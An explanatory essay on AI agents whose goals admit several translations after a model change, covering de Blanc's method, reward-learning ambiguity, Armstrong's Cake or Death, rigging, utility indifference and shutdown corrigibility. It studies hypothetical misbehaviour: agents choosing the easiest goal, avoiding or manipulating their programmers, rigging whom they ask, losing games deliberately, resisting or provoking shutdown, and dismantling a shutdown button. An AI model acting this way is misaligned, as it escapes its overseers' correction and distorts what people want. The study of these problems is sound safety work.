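# Acting when a goal has several valid translations: averaging, maximin, agreement and asking

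## How one goal comes to have several valid translations

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that uses a model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions and takes the action whose results best serve its goal. The goal must be stated in terms that the model contains. An agent that learns will eventually replace its model with a better one, which may not contain the things the agent's goal refers to. People who study artificial agents call this an *ontological crisis*, an ontology being the set of objects and states that a model treats as real.

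An agent resolves the crisis by translating its goal, but often several translations fit the old goal equally well, and they may recommend different or even opposite actions. If the agent picks one itself, it may settle on whichever is easiest to satisfy. It can more safely average over the candidate translations, guard against the worst of them, act only where they agree, or ask which one the human meant. All four methods need a set of candidates, so they also need an account of where the candidates come from and what makes two of them fit equally well.

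### Utility functions and world models

A *utility function* assigns a number to every state of the world, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. Few actions have certain results, so for each action the agent multiplies each possible result's number by its probability and adds up the products. This sum is the action's *expected utility*, and the agent takes the action with the highest one.

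The *unit* and *zero point* of a utility function are arbitrary. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, gives an example in which no ice cream has a utility of €0, vanilla €5 and chocolate €8. An even chance of chocolate or nothing then has an expected utility of €4, a certain vanilla €5, and a 70% chance of chocolate €5.60. Doubling every number or adding 5 to each leaves the order of these three options unchanged, though multiplying by a negative number would reverse every preference. The function records only that vanilla is better than nothing, that chocolate is better than vanilla, and that the second step is 60% as large as the first. The arbitrary scale is harmless for a single agent, but it becomes a problem when somebody wants to add or compare the numbers of two utility functions, because neither function specifies how many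 of its units equal one unit of the other.

A simple *world model* has a list of states, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for which observation the agent receives in each state. The *old model* is the one in which someone first stated the goal, and the *new model* is the better one that replaces it. A utility function over the old model assigns a number to each old state, but none to the states of the new model.

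Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal does too. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer fundamental, and the model may not refer to them at all. If it doesn't, the agent can't work out how good a given state is.

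Writing the goal as a description, which the agent matches to an item later, does not always avoid this problem. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent first learns a model and then searches it for whatever matches the description, such as the health of a person named John Smith. This works only if the learned model has a matching variable, and the paper concedes that it may have none. The description is therefore a prior assumption about the world, which may be false. Two variables might also match it equally well, which is the harder case.

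### De Blanc's method

De Blanc wanted a systematic way to translate a goal from an agent's old model of the world to its new one. He uses small models with finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving from any state to any other, and another matrix $A$ holds the probability of each observation in each state. The two models share actions and observations, because those belong to the agent's body and don't change when its theory of the world does.

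His translation runs from new states to old ones. The old goal $U$ is defined only on old states, so the agent needs a map $\phi$ from each new state to an old one. Each new state gets the utility of the old state it maps to, which makes the new goal $U \circ \phi$. The map may be uncertain. If it sends a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, the new state gets the weighted average of their utilities.

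A good map, on de Blanc's account, depends only on the structure of the two models and ignores the names of their states. If the models have identical structure (mathematicians call them isomorphic), the map should match them up perfectly, and if they have nearly identical structure it should come near to a perfect match. To measure how near, he brings in a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new, and tests whether each model can stand in for the other:

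1. Take a state of the new model and use $\phi$ to turn it into a probability distribution over old states.
2. Apply an action in the old model, using its matrix $T_0^x$.
3. Use $\psi$ to turn the result back into new states.
4. Compare this roundabout prediction with the direct one from the new model, $T_1^x$.

The same test runs in the other direction, with the new model standing in for the old, and a similar comparison covers the observations. Each comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D$, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution substitutes for another. It is zero when the two agree, grows as they part, and becomes infinite if the substitute gives probability zero to something that can in fact happen. The method then looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total:

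$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

(De Blanc writes $\phi^{-1}$ for $\psi$ and warns that it may not be a true inverse. His displayed formula also has an extra map in the observation terms, which makes the matrices impossible to multiply, so the version above follows his prose.) To find the minimum, he used hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and makes small changes that improve the total until no small change does.

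His test case is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places in a row. It can step left or right, it stays put if it walks into an end wall, and it can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The program ran ten times, found several local optima (maps that no small change improves, though a quite different map might be better), and gave this as its best map:

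| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old place 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old place 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old place 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old place 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how one new place maps to the old places. The ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, and the middle of the five new places maps to the second or third old place with a probability of about one half each. The original goal gave utility 1 to old place 4 and 0 to the rest, so the translated goal gives 1 to new place 5 and 0 to the rest. The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as almost anyone would expect.

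De Blanc mentions a rival answer, though he thinks it stretches plausibility: perhaps the agent should stand one step short of the right end, at new place 4 (the fourth from the left), since the corridor is longer than it had believed. In the old model the right end and the fourth place were the same, but in the longer corridor they are different. The method favors the right end because the agent's sensors mark the ends, so a map that sent new place 4 to the old right end would get the observations wrong. If the goal had been to stand in the second old place, the sensors would not have helped, and the same matrix would have given utility 1 to new place 2 and 0.503 to the middle place. The 0.503 is a strange result because the original goal could only be met or not met. It arises because the map is uncertain about which old place the middle place corresponds to, and the method turns that uncertainty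 into a half-strength preference.

De Blanc also multiplies the two maps together to show that a round trip nearly recovers the starting point. This is true for the ends but not for the middle. A trip from the middle new place into the old model and back returns to the middle with probability only 0.276, and goes to each of its neighbours with probability about 0.36.

### An exact tie

In the corridor, the goal has one best translation because the two ends are distinguishable. The method breaks down when states can't be told apart. Suppose the old model has two rooms, *a* and *b*, which give the agent the same reading. The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is and "switch" moves it to the other room. The goal is to be in room *a*, so $U(a) = 1$ and $U(b) = 0$. The new model also has two rooms, 1 and 2, with identical readings and the same two actions.

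One map turns 1 into *a* and 2 into *b*, and the other turns 1 into *b* and 2 into *a*. Each correctly predicts every reading and every effect of "stay" and "switch", so with its inverse as the second map, the total above is zero, the lowest possible. No other map reaches zero, because predicting "stay" correctly requires that mapping a room into the other model and back gives the same room, and only a one-to-one matching of the rooms does that.

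Under the first map the agent should be in room 1, and under the second it should be in room 2. These goals are exact opposites because each utility function is 1 minus the other, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. More data of the same kind cannot help, since both maps already fit perfectly. A compromise map that turns each new room into *a* or *b* with even chances doesn't help either. It discards the information about which room the agent is in, so it predicts "stay" and "switch" badly (its total is $8 \ln 2$, about 5.5), and the goal it yields has the value ½ everywhere, so the agent has nothing to pursue. A hill-climbing search would reach one of the perfect maps or the other, depending on the random numbers it started from.

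The tie is exact only if the agent uses nothing but the structure of the models. If it knew that it was in room *a* at the moment of the change, and also that it was in room 1, it would know which translation to use. De Blanc's procedure ignores such facts by design, since it compares only the models and not the agent's beliefs about where it is in them. In practice, such facts will break many symmetries, but not necessarily all of them.

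### Near-ties and cases the old model never covered

Exact symmetry is probably not the most common source of rival translations. Two maps can also fit almost equally well, and then their ranking depends on how fit is measured. De Blanc's total error treats the old matrices as the truth in some terms and the new ones in others. It also gives errors about observations and errors about movement equal weight, though another reasonable person might have weighted them differently. He calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is not computationally tractable for large models, so anyone applying it at scale would be comparing approximate minima of a score that is itself one choice among several. A small lead under such a score is a poor reason to discard the second-best map, though how small a lead is too small is a matter of judgement.

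A new model can also include cases that the old one could not describe. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. The machine's designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Later the machine learns nuclear physics, and the obvious translation of "carbon atom" is "nucleus with six protons and its electrons". Carbon-14 fits this description and forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12, but it has two extra neutrons. The old goal was definite about everything its designers could describe, but it does not determine whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

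Arbital also discusses how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have many of the same parts as human brains, in different sizes, but who lack recursive language. When people applied the concept of "person" only to whole human beings, they didn't have to decide how to treat such a mixture. Anyone who restates the concept in terms of brain parts and abilities makes that decision, whether or not they notice. On this view, some translations are partly moral decisions, which can't be settled by measuring predictive fit, because a goal that counts carbon-14 and a goal that excludes it are consistent with exactly the same physics.

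### Goals that human feedback leaves undistinguished

The same plurality appears when an agent learns its goal from human ratings, even if nobody's model has changed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, worked out exactly how much such ratings leave open. They assume that a person judges a course of events by its *features*, such as how simple or how risky it is. Each feature $\omega$ has a reward $R_\omega$, positive or negative, and the true value of a course of events is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by its reward. The person never sees the true strengths, however. Shown an observation $o$, the person forms a belief $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ about how strongly each feature is present, and gives the rating

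$$\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega .$$

Suppose another assignment of rewards, $R'$, makes this sum zero for every observation the person rates. Adding $R'$ to the true rewards $R$ changes no rating, so the ratings fit $R$ and $R + R'$ equally well. Lang and Forré prove that every goal that remains possible is the true one plus some such $R'$. They also show that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the observations, written as lists of feature strengths, can be added and scaled to produce the feature list of every possible course of events.

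In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates four blocks of computer code, whose features are security vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. The evaluator's list of beliefs about each block therefore has a zero for vulnerabilities, so the ratings fit any reward for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. An agent could learn from honest ratings that it should write insecure code. Adding a fifth block, in which the evaluator spots the vulnerability, removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misreads the earlier block. This assumes that the learner knows exactly what the evaluator believed about each block. Lang and Forré regard that assumption as unrealistic, and much of their paper weakens it. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments on real raters.

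Another of their examples resembles the two rooms. A robot hand moves on a two-by-two grid and can press a button, and the human watches from below and can't tell up from down. A reward of +1 for pressing in one state and −1 for pressing in its up-down mirror image therefore cancels out of every rating. If the designers know in advance that the human does not care which way up the scene is, they can remove the ambiguity by ruling out every goal that treats mirror images differently. This would not work for the two rooms, because the goal there was to be in one of two mirror-image rooms and not in the other, so the rule would exclude the correct goal.

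### Could the agent keep its old model?

All of this seems avoidable if the agent always keeps the terms in which its goal makes sense. One way is to define the goal over the agent's own inputs, which remain the same whatever theory it holds. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of an agent with unlimited computing power, maximises the signal arriving in its reward channel. De Blanc rejects this approach because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. If the goal of Arbital's diamond machine is for its camera to show diamonds, pictures of diamonds held in front of the lens would satisfy it.

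Another way is to fix the physics, so that the goal never needs translating. Arbital describes a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms, with a utility function that counts the diamond in each one directly. When this agent meets evidence for quantum physics, it cannot conclude that the world is quantum-mechanical, because none of its hypotheses describe such a world. The simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the imagined computer, and we can't predict what it would do in ours. Its goal is still well defined but no longer refers to the diamonds its designers had in mind.

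An agent could also predict with the new model and use the old one only to score outcomes. This is more sensible, but the agent still needs the map $\phi$ to decide which old state each predicted future corresponds to. In the two-room example, two maps are perfect, so the agent still has to choose between them.

There is also reason to think that real agents will have to change models. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, points out that such an agent is smaller than its world. It cannot hold a fully detailed model of that world, so the truth is not among its starting hypotheses, and it cannot learn only by ruling out the false ones. The survey also contains the best reply for the objector. Demski and Garrabrant observe that what humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, the kind with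 tables and chairs in them, and that human values therefore survive upheavals in fundamental physics. People went on caring about chairs after the discovery of the electron. This protects many goals from many discoveries, but it gives no protection when the high-level model itself changes. Demski and Garrabrant say in a footnote that they would like to be able to say something about that case. Such a change does not require new physics and can come from information as ordinary as the contents of a heating catalogue.

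### The warm room

Suppose an agent has the instruction "keep the room warm". Its old model has a single quantity, warmth. In every case that the agent or its designers have ever met, the air in the room and the people in it warmed up and cooled down together, so one quantity was enough. Then the agent acquires a better model, in which the temperature of the air and how warm people feel are separate quantities that can come apart. Moving air chills people, for example, and radiant heat can warm them while the air stays cool. "Warm" now has two candidate translations:

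| State in the new model | Warm by air temperature (A) | Warm by how people feel (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Air warm, people feel warm | yes | yes |
| Air warm, people feel cold | yes | no |
| Air cold, people feel warm | no | yes |
| Air cold, people feel cold | no | no |

A *candidate translation* is a utility function over the new model that fits the old goal as well as any rival does. Past cases all fall in the top and bottom rows, where A and B agree, so they give no reason to prefer either. Lang and Forré's analysis shows the same thing numerically. Suppose the two features are warm air and people feeling warm, and every rated case had both or neither. Then a rating reveals only the sum of the two rewards. Rewards of 1 for warm air and 0 for felt warmth fit the ratings, but so do 0 and 1, ½ and ½, or 3 and −2. To keep the example small, we assume that A and B are the only candidates and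 fit equally well. Whether one of them is nonetheless the *right* one is a separate question.

The agent has four plans, plus the option of doing nothing, which serves as the *default*, the point of comparison for the rest. A forced-air furnace heats the air strongly but blows a draught across everybody in the room. Radiant panels warm people directly and draw the power that had been heating the air, so the air cools. Gentle heating raises the air temperature moderately and makes people feel slightly warmer. Draught-proofing the windows helps a little on both counts. The utilities are stipulated:

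| Plan | A: air temperature | B: how warm people feel |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Furnace | 10 | −6 |
| Radiant panels | −4 | 6 |
| Gentle heating | 5 | 1 |
| Draught-proofing | 2 | 2 |

Within a column, the relative sizes of the differences between utilities are meaningful. Under A, gentle heating is exactly halfway from doing nothing to the furnace, and under B, draught-proofing is a third of the way from doing nothing to the panels. Comparisons between columns mean much less. Both candidates give doing nothing a 0 because that is a convenient zero point, and multiplying all of column B by 10 would leave B's preferences unchanged, though the furnace would then score 10 under A and −60 under B.

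The furnace is the best plan on reading A and the worst on reading B, while the panels are the worst on A and the best on B. Gentle heating and draught-proofing are both better than doing nothing on either reading, but neither is ever the best plan. The agent's choice from this table depends on the rule it follows, and the least demanding rule lets it choose a column.

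## Why an agent that picks its own translation tends to pick the easiest

Suppose the designers of the heating agent leave it to decide for itself whether "warm" refers to the air (A) or to how people feel (B). This *free choice* may seem harmless, because both candidate translations fit the old goal equally well. But there is an argument that the agent will favour whichever is easier to satisfy:

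1. The old goal doesn't rank the states of the new model, so the agent can't use it to compare plans.
2. The agent therefore scores each candidate translation by the utility it could obtain after adopting it.
3. The candidates differ in how much utility the agent could obtain.
4. The agent adopts the candidate that offers the most.

In the warm-room table, the best plan under A is the furnace, with a utility of 10, and the best plan under B is the radiant panels, with 6. The agent adopts A and runs the furnace, which has a utility of −6 under B. It chooses A only because the equipment heats air better than it heats people, regardless of what the person who wanted a warm room meant.

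In the example of the two identical rooms, the agent wants to be in room *a* but has lost track of which room that was. Its current room is *a* under one translation and *b* under the other. If the agent values every moment spent in the right room, it gets more value under the first translation, because under the second it would first have to move. So it adopts the first translation and stays where it is, and it would have done the same in the other room.

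### What else could the agent judge by?

The most doubtful claim is that the agent scores a translation by the utility it would obtain afterwards. An agent with a working goal has good reason not to judge a change of goal that way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models agents that can rewrite their own utility function. It proves that if an agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will hold at that moment, its best policy is to install one that gives every situation the maximum value. In the paper's example, the designers ask an agent to play chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it set its utility to 1 permanently, whether or not it wins.

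They also proved that an agent makes only harmless changes to itself if it foresees the effects of rewriting its goal and judges them by its current utility function. A chess-playing agent of this kind would foresee that it would play worse chess with a constant utility function, so it would leave its function alone.

This protection requires a current utility function that ranks the outcomes, and the agent no longer has a complete one after it changes models. The old goal still ranks warm air and comfortable people above cold air and cold people, because A and B agree about those cases. It also rules out the chess player's trick, since a goal that gives everything the maximum value is not a translation of "keep the room warm". But it doesn't rank the outcomes on which the candidates disagree.

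There are other ways to choose. An agent could toss a coin, or keep the first good translation that its search finds, as de Blanc's hill-climbing program would. Neither method favours the easy translation, though neither favours the intended one. So the free-choice argument depends on the agent's design and is not a law about all agents. The design in question is an easy one to build by accident, however. A programmer who lists every pair of a translation and a plan, scores each pair by its own translation, and tells the agent to take the highest score has built it:

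$$\max_i \max_p U_i(p)$$

Here $U_i(p)$ is the utility of plan $p$ under candidate $i$. A maximiser treats the translation as one more thing to optimise.

### Easiest in whose units?

If we triple every number in column B, the column still represents the same preferences, but the panels score 18, so the agent adopts B and installs them. Any multiplier above 10/6, or about 1.67, has the same effect. So does adding 5 to every number in column B, which gives the panels a score of 11. Which translation is easiest therefore depends on an arbitrary unit and zero point as well as on what the equipment can do.

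Philosophers face the same problem in theories about people whose values change. Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that such a person should maximise a weighted average of their present and future utilities. Simon Goldstein suggests building AI systems this way so that they accept changes of goal. In his example, a machine has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. It can make 500 more, for 1,000 in total, or adopt a new goal and make 500 staples. If the new goal values a staple at 10, switching scores 500 by the present goal and 5,000 by the future one. With equal weights the average is 2,750, against 1,000 for keeping its goal, so the machine switches. If a staple were worth 1, the average would be 500 and it would keep its goal. The options break even at 3 per staple.

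Goldstein notes that such a machine has an incentive to make its own utility function more generous, or to manipulate people into doing so. Pettigrew's remedy is to give less weight to future selves whose values differ more from the present self's. That could discourage inflated units, but it doesn't help choose between A and B, since both are equally close to the old goal.

Rescaling each candidate so that its best plan scores 1 would also remove the preference for A, since A and B would then tie. In other cases the candidates already share a scale. De Blanc's method, for example, yields candidates that all use the old goal's numbers. Suppose the old goal was worth 1 if the room was warm and 0 if it wasn't, and that the furnace would warm the air with probability 0.95 while the panels would make people feel warm with probability 0.6. Then A's expected value is 0.95 and B's is 0.6, so the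 agent picks A, which is easier in the ordinary sense that it is more likely to succeed. When the scales are unrelated, the agent simply picks the translation with the biggest numbers.

### Cake or Death

Designers could take away the agent's free choice by giving it a weight for each candidate goal and having it update the weights as it learns what people want, but it can still have an incentive to favour the easy goal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows this with an example named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent is unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths, and gives each goal a weight of one half. It can make either one cake or three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which goal is correct. Asking uses none of its resources, and the answer will settle the question.

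Armstrong's agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_w P(w \mid e, a) \sum_u P(C(u) \mid w)\, u(w)$$

where $w$ is a possible world, $e$ is the evidence so far, and $C(u)$ means that utility function $u$ is correct. "Correct" refers only to whatever the agent's program treats as settling its goal. The agent therefore weighs the utility of each world by the probability of that world and by the probability, in that world, that each goal is correct.

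In the *naive* version of the problem, the designers use one pair of weights for all the worlds that might follow an action. The agent then values the results of asking with weights of one half, whatever the answer turns out to be. If the programmer answers "cake", the agent will bake one cake, which it now values at ½ × 1 = 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at ½ × 3 = 1.5. The answers are equally likely, so asking is worth 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. It judges what it will do after learning by what it values before learning, so it treats baking the cake as a waste of effort. The same rule stops the chess player from corrupting its goal, but here it stops the agent from improving its goal.

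Making the weights depend on the world corrects this. In a world where the programmer answers "cake", cakes have a weight of 1, and in a world where the answer is "death", deaths do. *Cake, or death!*, a blog post that preceded the paper, gives the new value of asking as ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. This is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

But suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Its weights still change only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it will bake one cake and value it at 1. If it doesn't ask, its weights stay at one half each and three deaths are worth 1.5. So it avoids the question and causes three deaths. Armstrong calls this the *sophisticated* version.

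If the agent could instead make three cakes or one death, the same foreseen answer would be worth 3 units of utility, compared with 1.5 for staying ignorant. The agent would then sacrifice up to 1.5 units to get someone to give that answer.

| Situation | Asking | Not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Naive weights, answer unknown | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weights that depend on the world, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
| The same, agent foresees "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
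| The same, but three cakes or one death | 3 | 1.5 |

### No action may shift the expected weights

Armstrong's solution borrows a property of ordinary beliefs. If you are certain that tomorrow's forecast will convince you that it will rain, you should already be convinced. More generally, your present probability must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold after new evidence. Armstrong requires the same of an agent's weights over goals, and calls the requirement *conservation of expected ethics*:

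$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u)) \quad \text{for every goal } u \text{ and action } a$$

The agent can still learn by asking, which may move the weight on cakes from one half to 0 or 1, provided the agent considers both results equally likely beforehand. But if it knows the programmer will say "cake", the weight on cakes must already be 1. It will then bake a cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

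A commenter on *Cake, or death!* argued that an agent that updates its beliefs properly doesn't need this extra rule if we describe worlds fully enough. If the description of a world includes what the programmer would say if asked, an agent that knows the answer already knows which kind of world it is in. The problem arises because the example's worlds include only what actually happens, so a world in which nobody asks contains no answer. In the discussion of a 2014 post, *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, a reply compares the agent to a child who knows that his mother would forbid him a cookie if he asked. He thinks taking one becomes wrong only when she says so, so he takes a cookie without asking. The logic of belief doesn't rule out such an agent, so designers have to build the requirement in.

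The requirement is still too weak, because a single statement can combine facts and values. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is which before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy thing, which has a weight of one half, so it expects a utility of 1.5. Then a reliable source tells it that the correct goal is the hard one. Its weights on cakes and deaths remain at one half each, because it doesn't yet know which is hard, so the requirement holds. But it now expects to make one of the correct thing, for a utility of 1, so it would rather not have heard. If the source were going to say that the correct goal is the easy one, the agent would expect a utility of 3 and would very much want to hear it.

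The 2014 post has a version with a much larger loss. The agent gets one attempt at making either a cake or a death. One task is certain to succeed, and the other succeeds with probability 0.1. Before the agent hears anything, its expected utility is 0.275. Once it learns that the correct goal is the hard one, it can't expect more than 0.1, even if it goes on to learn everything else, so it might manipulate or kill the speaker to avoid being told this.

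Armstrong therefore strengthens the requirement so that it holds given any fact $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

If asking would teach the agent that the hard goal is correct, then its weight on deaths must already be 0, because deaths are easy. It will make the hard thing anyway, so it has no reason to avoid the sentence.

Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, gives cruder cases that pass the unconditional test. The agent could build a robot that rewires people to answer at random, or one that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to give the opposite. If the two answers were equally likely at first, neither robot changes the expected weights. The conditional version rules out both robots, as long as the facts it covers include what people would have said if left alone. Given that someone would have said "cake", the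 expected weight on cakes drops from 1 to ½ with the randomizing robot and to 0 with the reversing one. But Armstrong had already admitted that he didn't know how to design an agent that satisfies the conditional version, and that it might be too strong to be useful.

### Rigging

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turned these ideas into a general theory. It covers agents that try to maximise their *reward function*, which serves as a utility function, while still learning what it is. The main example is a child who asks a parent what career to pursue. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right goal, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 if medicine is the right goal. Whichever parent the child asks, that parent's answer settles which goal is right.

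*Rigging* means steering a process that is supposed to discover the goal towards the goal one prefers. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy can't change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the agent is only finding out about something that its actions can't affect. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment $\mu$, such that after any history $h$ of actions and observations

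$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The same child, asking the same question, can be in any of these situations, depending on what it believes about its parents:

| What the child believes | Kind of learning process |
|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | riggable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | unriggable but influenceable |
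| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | uninfluenceable |

If the child knows that its parents disagree, it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whatever the right career is. By either reward function, she is then the worse person to ask. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. The heating agent could likewise choose its translation freely by choosing whom to ask. If the building manager would answer A and the people in the room would answer B, asking the manager leads to a utility of 10 and asking the others leads to 6. The agent would ask the manager even if doing so lowered its utility by nearly 4 more than asking the others.

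When all four combinations are equally likely, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, so the child can't push its expected goal in either direction. But no rule $\eta$ fits. Hearing "banker" from the mother makes banking certainly right, so it must be right in every environment where she would say "banker". By the same reasoning, medicine must be certainly right in every environment where the father would say "doctor". Both can't be certainly right in the environment where she would say "banker" and he would say "doctor".

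A chess example shows the danger of such a process most clearly. A coin flip will decide which side an agent plays. If it plays white, its reward function is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise, and if it plays black, the reverse. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps them, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Armstrong's stronger condition would rule out this process, since the swap reverses the agent's goal given that the coin lands heads.

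Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same observation probabilities and the same expected reward function after every history. The best behaviour is therefore the same for both.

The chess player shows why this is little comfort. Suppose a second player has wanted white to win, or black to win, since before the game. Its special action doesn't change its goal, only which side the coin gives it. If it doesn't take the action, it plays for the side it wants to win, and if it does, it plays for the other side. This player makes the same observations with the same probabilities, and it also does best by taking the action and losing on purpose. But it isn't manipulating anything, because it gets what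 it wanted all along. The two players behave identically and differ only in whether the action changes the goal or the side, so we can't use the mathematics of reward to tell which of them we have built.

### The counterfactual remedy

An agent that maximises whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. Armstrong and colleagues make any learning process uninfluenceable by replacing "what will people say?" with "what would people have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy?" If the instruction refers to what someone *would have* written had nobody turned the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own message, because that message is no evidence of what the person would have written.

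The researchers tested the idea on a simulated grid of four squares by three. An agent can collect money, which is worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. It loses 0.1 each turn and learns its goal by visiting a parent. The father is nearer than the mother. An agent that visits neither gives each goal a weight of one half. They trained a standard agent and a counterfactual agent 1,000 times for each set of beliefs about the parents, using Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk to the mother, so its goal was whatever she would say. They judged both agents by her answer.

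| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The standard agent does worst when both parents would say "doctor". Asking would limit it to a doctor's prospects, so it asks nobody and goes straight for the money, just as the Cake or Death agent avoids its programmer. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it walks to the mother even though it already knows her answer, which wastes 0.4. When all the combinations are equally likely, it asks the father because he is closer.

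That last comparison partly reflects the choice of the mother as the standard, since the counterfactual agent is designed to follow her. The walk was wasted by either standard, because going straight to the money would have been better by both reward functions. These tiny worlds were built to exhibit each failure, so they show that the mechanism works as the theory predicts, but not how often larger systems would behave this way.

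The remedy also needs a sensible default, and *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes a situation designed to have none. In it, 100 people would answer "cake" and one would answer "death". The agent is about to create 1,000 more people, of whichever type it likes, and then put its question to one person of its choosing. Without the agent there would be no new generation, so it is unclear whose answers would have counted. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. And an instruction to find out what a parent would say has to define "parent" and "say", and a later change of model could give those words several translations too.

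### The indifferent agent

A rival remedy lets the agent's goal change but removes any benefit from causing or preventing the change. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced the idea for an AI that someone can destroy with a detonator, and the 2015 paper extends it to changes of goal. Suppose an agent with utility function $u$ receives a signal to adopt $v$. Its overall utility becomes

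$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid u \to v) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid u \to u)$$

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. The agent loses what it expects to gain from the new goal and receives what it would have expected if it had kept the old one. To give "if it had kept the old one" a definite meaning, the signal passes through a random device that has a minute chance of blocking it for good.

Suppose the heating agent has adopted A and hears that it should adopt B. Under B it expects 6 from the panels. The formula subtracts that 6 and adds the 10 it would have got from the furnace, so it expects 10 whether or not it switches. If B's unit were three times as large, the sum would be 18 − 18 + 10, still 10. The arbitrary unit cancels out, unlike in the free choice. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues $u$ before the change and $v$ after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

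Without such a correction, the scale matters a great deal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper about getting machines to accept correction, considers an agent that follows its normal goal until someone presses a shutdown button, and then values shutting down. The paper proves that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept some loss to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will accept some loss to bring the press about. In the second case, it might deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing the button. Making the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed removes both incentives.

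Indifference has a price:

- **Neglect.** The agent has no reason to protect the mechanism that changes its goal. Armstrong notes that it may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials. It may also build other agents that lack the mechanism.
- **Short-sightedness.** Before the change it will sacrifice anything that it is going to value later for a tiny gain now. A heating agent that pursues A today and expects to pursue B tomorrow would sell the radiant panels for a fraction of a degree of extra air temperature.
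- **Passivity.** It doesn't mind learning what its goal should be, but it doesn't seek to learn it either. Adding a taste for learning destroys the balance, although Armstrong expects that designers could calculate the effect precisely.

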